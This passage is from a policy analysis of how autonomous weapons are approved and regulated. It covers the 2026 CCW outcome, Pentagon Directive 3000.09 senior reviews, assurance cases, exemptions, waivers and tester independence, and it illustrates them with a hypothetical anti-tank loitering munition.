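The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule a single objection can block an agreement. Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons, and had said in September that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

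The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group is to elaborate an international instrument by consensus over 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Switzerland called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing.

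A team that starts designing the munition now will probably make most of its irreversible choices before the talks end. It could still use the September text to anticipate possible requirements. Leaving room for an abort link or a self-destruct device is easy at the concept stage, and a later treaty might require one.

### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States has put more effort into voluntary commitments, mainly through the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it say they should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their military AI within the law. They also say they should test it rigorously, make sure that software that keeps learning hasn't lost critical safety features, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

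The declaration covers all military AI, including the headquarters software that the CCW's definition may miss. But it isn't legally binding, and no body checks compliance. The Pentagon still cited it and its 58 endorsements in September 2025. It now has more competition because the United Nations has opened another forum on military AI, as Vestner and Cleobury (2026) describe in *AI in the Military Domain*.

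## Who approves the system, and on what evidence

By the end of the trials, the army has thousands of scored pictures, results from a few dozen launches, a file of hazards and a lawyer's opinion. Somebody has to decide whether all of this together is enough to justify giving troops the munition, and sign for that decision. In the United States, three senior officials do this for most autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding. They won't have time to go through the raw results, so they depend heavily on somebody else's summary.

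### An assurance case for the munition

An assurance case is a written argument that links test evidence to a specific safety claim about the fielded system. Its main use is to make explicit the assumptions people make when they draw conclusions from test results.

One example of a claim about the munition is, "When troops use it inside its operating envelope, at most 1 in 100 of its attacks are on vehicles that the recognition model mistook for tanks."

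The evidence comes from flights with the stand-in aircraft. Suppose the model mistook 6 of 20,000 other vehicles for tanks and correctly nominated 930 of 1,000 tanks. Testers could then say with 95% confidence that the true rate of mistaking other vehicles for tanks is below 5.9 in 10,000, and the 93% of tanks nominated is safely above the required 90%. If a model only just met both limits in a box with 4 tanks and 60 other vehicles, slightly under 1% of its nominations would be wrong.

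That supports the claim only if four other statements are true:

| Statement | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The munition carries the model that the testers flew. | Version records, and a comparison of labels on the munition's own processor | A depot loads last year's file. |
| The vehicles under the flights resemble those in the war. | Flights over several regions, with staged ambulances, smoke and decoys | The enemy brings a machine that nobody staged. |
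| The munition dives only at vehicles that the model has nominated. | Bench tests and 59 live launches | A guidance error takes it into the car behind the tank. |
| The box holds at least 4 tanks and at most 60 other vehicles. | Drone pictures that the operator checks before launch | The tanks leave before the munition arrives. |

The last statement is the weakest, because it depends on the enemy and the reconnaissance, which the flights didn't test. Suppose the tanks have left in one launch out of five. Of 1,000 launches, 800 find tanks, and about 8 of those end in a wrong attack. The other 200 search a box the tanks have left, where every nomination is a mistake, and about 7 of them end in an attack. That makes 15 wrong attacks out of about 807, or nearly 2%, so the claim is false even though the model performed exactly as it did in the tests.

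More flights over tractors wouldn't fix this. The army would do better to find out how often tanks are still in place 20 minutes after a drone sees them, or to forbid launches unless a drone has seen the tanks in the last five minutes.

Doubts about the separate statements also add up. If the officials are 95% sure of each of the four, they may be only 80% sure that all four are true.

A serious weakness of this method is that the document's author usually wants the system approved. Britain, where such a document is called a safety case, learned this after a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed it, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. It seems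 wise to pay a second team to argue that the claim is false, and to give the officials both documents.

### What the two senior reviews check

Directive 3000.09 requires two reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding, and three officials have to approve at each. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. The directive gives the officials a list of things to verify at each review, but it doesn't require an assurance case.

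The lists from the Department of Defense differ mainly in that the first deals with designs and plans and the second with results:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it. | Demonstrations show that the weapon, displays, doctrine and training allow it. |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the intended limits, or stops or asks the operator. | No separate item |
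| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon take account of it. | No separate item |
| Safety and security | The design minimises failures and their consequences. | The safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use. |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, to a standard that fits the consequences of a wrong attack. | Tests assess the weapon in realistic conditions and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly. |
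| Training | No separate item | Operators and commanders have adequate training and use it. |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete. | A legal review is complete. |

Both reviews also check that any AI is consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI.

At the first review, the officials would see the munition's drawings, its safety margins and a plan for 20,000 sightings. They could still ask for a second source of position data at little cost. By the second review, the army would have spent most of the money, and refusing approval would be much harder.

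The limit on area is fairly recent. Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, points out that the 2012 directive limited only how long an engagement could last. He led the group that drafted that first version, and he reads the new text as ruling out any autonomous weapon without bounds in time and geography.

The second list has two gaps. Read literally, it requires tests to "assess" the weapon's performance, but doesn't require that performance to be good enough. A thorough test report would satisfy that item even if it found that 1 attack in 20 went wrong. The officials could still refuse approval, because the directive's general policy requires the department to minimise failures, but if they approve the weapon, they needn't state the error rate they accepted. The second list also has no separate item for the risk to non-targets, which appears only in the first review, when it is still a prediction.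 An assurance case with a measured rate of wrong attacks would fill both gaps.

This account is based on the 2023 text because no replacement seems to have become public by early December. CSIS notes that the White House order for annual reviews puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Previously, a version could remain in force for up to 10 years, and the department reissued the 2012 text in 2017 without changing its substance. If the directive changes every year, a munition that takes four years to develop could pass its first review under one set of rules and its second under another. The first approval should therefore record which version applied.

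### Weapons that need no senior review

Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against urgent or massed attacks. They may select only objects as targets.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects.
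- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a jammer that disables drones.

Exempt weapons still need tests, a legal review and the ordinary purchasing approvals. The department's purchasing rules are also supposed to require a written record of why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. According to Scharre, the old process never required programmes to check whether a weapon needed the additional review, so one that did could have gone ahead without it.

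The 2023 text widened the exemptions from special approval. A supervised weapon defending a base no longer has to be near the people it protects to qualify. Scharre explains that the old rule had kept people close enough to shut the weapon down by hand. A new exemption for uncrewed vehicles does not require the weapon to be for local defence against urgent or massed attacks. The department could put a supervised autonomous gun on a drone ship without special approval, and if the radio link failed, nobody would be aboard to switch the gun off.

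An exemption depends on how the army intends to use a weapon as well as on what the weapon can do. Even if the army kept the munition at a base and launched it only at tanks attacking that base, it probably wouldn't qualify for the second exemption. That exemption covers only weapons that an operator can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable, and during its first five minutes the munition may attack with its abort link jammed. A weapon that did qualify would still need specific approval before a commander sent it to search farmland, although its software hadn't changed.

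The review also excludes early research. In February 2023 Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update, as saying that the policy doesn't cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. According to the article, even the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes were still in that phase. Engineers may therefore have chosen the munition's cameras, warhead and radio before the first senior review.

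### The waiver for urgent military need

Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver applies only to the senior reviews, so the munition would still need realistic tests, trained operators and a legal review. However, the three officials would no longer have to check that these requirements had been met.

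A waiver can be reasonable. If enemy tanks are advancing and the munition has passed its trials, people could die during another month of waiting for signatures. But the directive doesn't define "urgent", and it sets no expiry date for waivers, so an emergency approval based on 20 launches could stay in place for years after the emergency.

Human Rights Watch wants the department to limit its use of waivers and be open about the reviews. The White House's June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against White House AI policy, and it sets tighter rules for exceptions to that requirement. An exception can last no more than a year, and the agency's head must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. A waiver for a weapon deserves at least as much care. One for the munition might last 90 days and cover only the kind of farmland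 where the trials took place.

### Changes that need new tests or a new review

Approval applies to a particular version of a weapon. Every later change needs safety tests, but the weapon needs a new senior review only if it differs "substantially" from the approved version in its software, missions or expected enemy countermeasures. Scharre calls this requirement, new in 2023, "particularly consequential".

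The rules are less clear about retraining. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says that a system must be tested again after any change to its operating state, for example through machine learning. But operating states are modes such as "searching" or "diving", and retraining can change which vehicles the munition attacks without changing its modes. The munition would need tests whether or not retraining counts as changing the operating state, but a new operating state can require many more.

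Applied to the munition, the rules might work like this:

| Change | Tests | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| New colours on the display | A short trial with operators | No |
| A model retrained on more pictures | Old and new pictures, with separate results for ambulances | Only if the results fall outside what the officials approved |
| A return to searching after an aborted dive | Tests of the new transition, and perhaps of the whole weapon | Possibly |
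| Lorries added to the target list | Recognition tests, flights and operator trials | Very probably |
| Launches over towns | The same, in towns | Very probably |

The word "substantially" is hard to apply when changes are small and frequent. Suppose the approved model mistakes 4 in 10,000 other vehicles for tanks, and each monthly update raises that rate by 5%. No single update would look substantial. In a test with 20,000 vehicles, the first would raise the expected number of mistakes from 8 to 8.4, an increase too small for testers to detect. But after nine updates the rate would be 6.2 in 10,000, above the munition's limit, and after twelve it would be 7.2.

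Testers should therefore compare each update with both the version that the officials approved and last month's version. The approval could also state limits, such as "up to 6 in 10,000 other vehicles, over farmland, against tanks". Engineers would then know when the system had gone outside those limits without having to argue over the wording.

### The wording, and the missing cases

Scharre and Human Rights Watch both consider "sufficient confidence" a weaker requirement than the 2012 directive's "ensure". Human Rights Watch counts six uses of "sufficient confidence" in the 2023 version and none in the 2012 version.

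The new wording is more accurate, because no test can ensure that a weapon will never fail. But unless someone specifies an acceptable failure rate and the level of confidence required that the weapon meets it, a programme office can call almost any result "sufficient".

Human Rights Watch also objects to the new definition of unintended engagement. The old one covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators didn't mean to attack, and the new one covers force "against" them. The organisation fears that this leaves out indirect harm, as when an attack damages infrastructure that civilians need. A Pentagon official said the change was meant to broaden the definition. The new text still includes unacceptable collateral damage, so the objection seems weaker for bystanders near a tank than for, say, patients whose hospital loses power when a munition cuts a cable.

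A more basic problem is that outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever been used. In 2019, more than six years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". In January 2023 an official told campaigners that he couldn't comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop (2023) asked the department again over several months and also got no clear answer. No later case seems to be public.

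The lack of cases has several possible explanations. Until 2019 the department may have had no weapon that required review. Programmes may have stayed in the experimental phase, or kept a person in charge of each target to avoid needing approval, in which case the policy worked as a deterrent. Or some weapons may have missed the review because nobody was obliged to ask whether they needed it. These explanations have very different implications for safety. The department could help by publishing how many weapons it had approved, refused and exempted each year, which would not show an enemy how to fool them.

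A department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds to the confusion by saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, as its definition of an autonomous weapon shows.

### The independence of the testers

A programme office wants its weapon to succeed, and it also controls much of the evidence. Suppose a munition whose error rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the office runs the test three times and reports only the best result, the chance of reporting a pass rises to 14%. A tester outside the programme who receives every result would notice the omission.

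Congress created the position of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. Under the directive, the director approves operational test plans for the largest programmes and others that the department designates, judges whether weapons under the office's oversight have been tested rigorously, and decides which changes require more testing. The office is also represented in the working group that supports the senior reviews.

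The test director doesn't have a vote, though. Of the officials who do, the research under secretary sets the standards for developmental testing and evaluates the tests, and the acquisition under secretary oversees purchasing. Both know the subject well, but neither is disinterested. The review would be more independent if the director had a vote, or at least if each request included the director's written opinion.

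In May 2025 Hegseth also ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous strength. He argued that it duplicated other work and slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The administration's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

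If ten weapons that learn each get a new model every month, the office would have 120 updates a year to check. At two working weeks per update, this would occupy five or six people full time, or about an eighth of the office, in addition to the staff needed to review ships and aircraft.

A programme that drops out of the office's oversight still has to be tested, because Directive 3000.09 applies either way. But the service that wants the weapon then has much more say over what counts as an adequate test. The new board that can waive non-statutory requirements might also waive the directive's requirements, because the directive is only department policy.

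Putting the rules into law would make them harder to set aside. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the senior review into law. Liang reports that the bill would also set criteria for testing, create a repository of failures and near misses, and make the test director responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against an adapting enemy. The director's office would have more work to do with a third of the money. The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

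The Senate text would affect the munition's design. It calls for records of the data and logic behind target selection, which the event recorder would supply, and for a means of ending an attack, which the abort link provides as long as the link is working. It also calls for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, but operators cannot fly the munition manually. Adding manual control late would require a new link, a new display and new training.

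The department may not carry out a law after it passes, as the missing AI testing sandbox shows. The White House memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI. It also asked for a plan for a national security test range, if Congress pays for it. Standard methods would help a small office because it could check ten munitions the same way.

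A new Autonomous Warfare Command may complicate the division of work. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the command operating by October 2027 and plans to consult Congress by the end of this year about the command's power to buy equipment. If Congress doesn't pass a law granting that power, the secretary can delegate existing powers to the command. The command might buy the munition, train its operators and use it in battle. The directive currently makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing, so an update ought to name the new command too.

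### British and Japanese rules

Britain's main rules for military AI, set out in Joint Service Publication 936 in November 2024, call for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. NATO's principles refer to appropriate judgement and care, and 42 states have called for "meaningful human control". Testers would have to turn each of these phrases into something measurable, as with the American phrase.

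The British rules differ more in scope. They apply to AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, including both the headquarters software that proposes a search area and the munition that searches it. They also require each major part of the ministry to name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. That makes it easier to find out who accepted a risk, though the officer still belongs to the organisation that wants the system.

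Japan's defence ministry published guidelines in June 2025 for research and development on equipment that uses AI. Officials first classify a project as high or low risk, depending on how much the AI affects the equipment's destructive power. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy check and a technical check. The government has long said it won't develop lethal weapons that work entirely without human involvement, so a proposal for one might well be refused at the start.

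The most useful part of the Japanese approach is its timing. Engineers answer questions during research, a stage the American senior review does not cover. A short American check at that stage, limited to the sensor, the link and the warhead, would take little effort.

### The case for speed, and the reply

The Pentagon's best argument for faster approval is that delay can kill people too. A base that waits six months for permission to use a jammer is exposed to drones in the meantime. In a memorandum of 28 September, Hegseth told officials to treat any delay in handling requests for counter-drone equipment as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

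Some of the memorandum's measures save time without reducing testing. A task force will keep a shared store of hazard assessments and approved safeguards, so ten bases that buy the same interceptor don't each have to analyse its battery from scratch. The department also wants to approve network connections in days or weeks instead of months for systems that have already passed their tests.

A corrected version, dated 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. This gives reviewers an incentive to approve, because a denial produces a report at once, but they may hear nothing about a wrong approval until there is an accident. The department's safety standard already requires a record of every risk that officials accept, so it would be fairer to read the two records together.

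*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new version also sends finished legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser and drops a line about coordinating a "fielding review". According to a footnote, the edits remove references to a particular deputy general counsel, so they don't show that the department has abolished the review. But they do send the lawyers' work through the task force, whose job is to speed things up. This matters because many autonomous counter-drone weapons would be exempt from senior review as base defences, which leaves the ordinary safety and legal reviews as the main checks.

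Critics reply that haste can also weaken the military. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that a rushed update to the directive could lead to attacks on friendly troops or on civilians in allied countries. A host government might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy who knew this could try to cause such an accident, for example by using decoys to lure a hastily fielded munition towards a village. Gallego doesn't estimate how likely this is, but the argument is good because it should persuade even someone who cares only about winning. He had received no answer when NOTUS spoke to him the following week.

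Horowitz is less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he would like Congress to put the human role in decisions to use force into law. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any AI policy may be out of date in six months and must account for what adversaries are introducing.

Another objection is that each rival's haste gives the other a reason to hurry. The White House memorandum justifies faster adoption partly by saying that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. Those competitors can point to American speed to justify their own. Suppose two armies each test a new munition for 12 months, and each wants to be three months ahead of the other. One cuts its tests to 9 months, the other to 6, the first to 3 and the second to none. Once the first also drops its tests, both armies have untested munitions and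 neither has a lead.

Real armies would probably stop well before that, because a munition that attacks its own side's tanks gives them little advantage. It is also uncertain whether one army would slow down if the other did. But the example suggests cutting waiting time first. If 5 of the 12 months are spent waiting for signatures, radio frequencies and network approval, eliminating those waits would let an army field the munition 5 months sooner without cutting any test launches.
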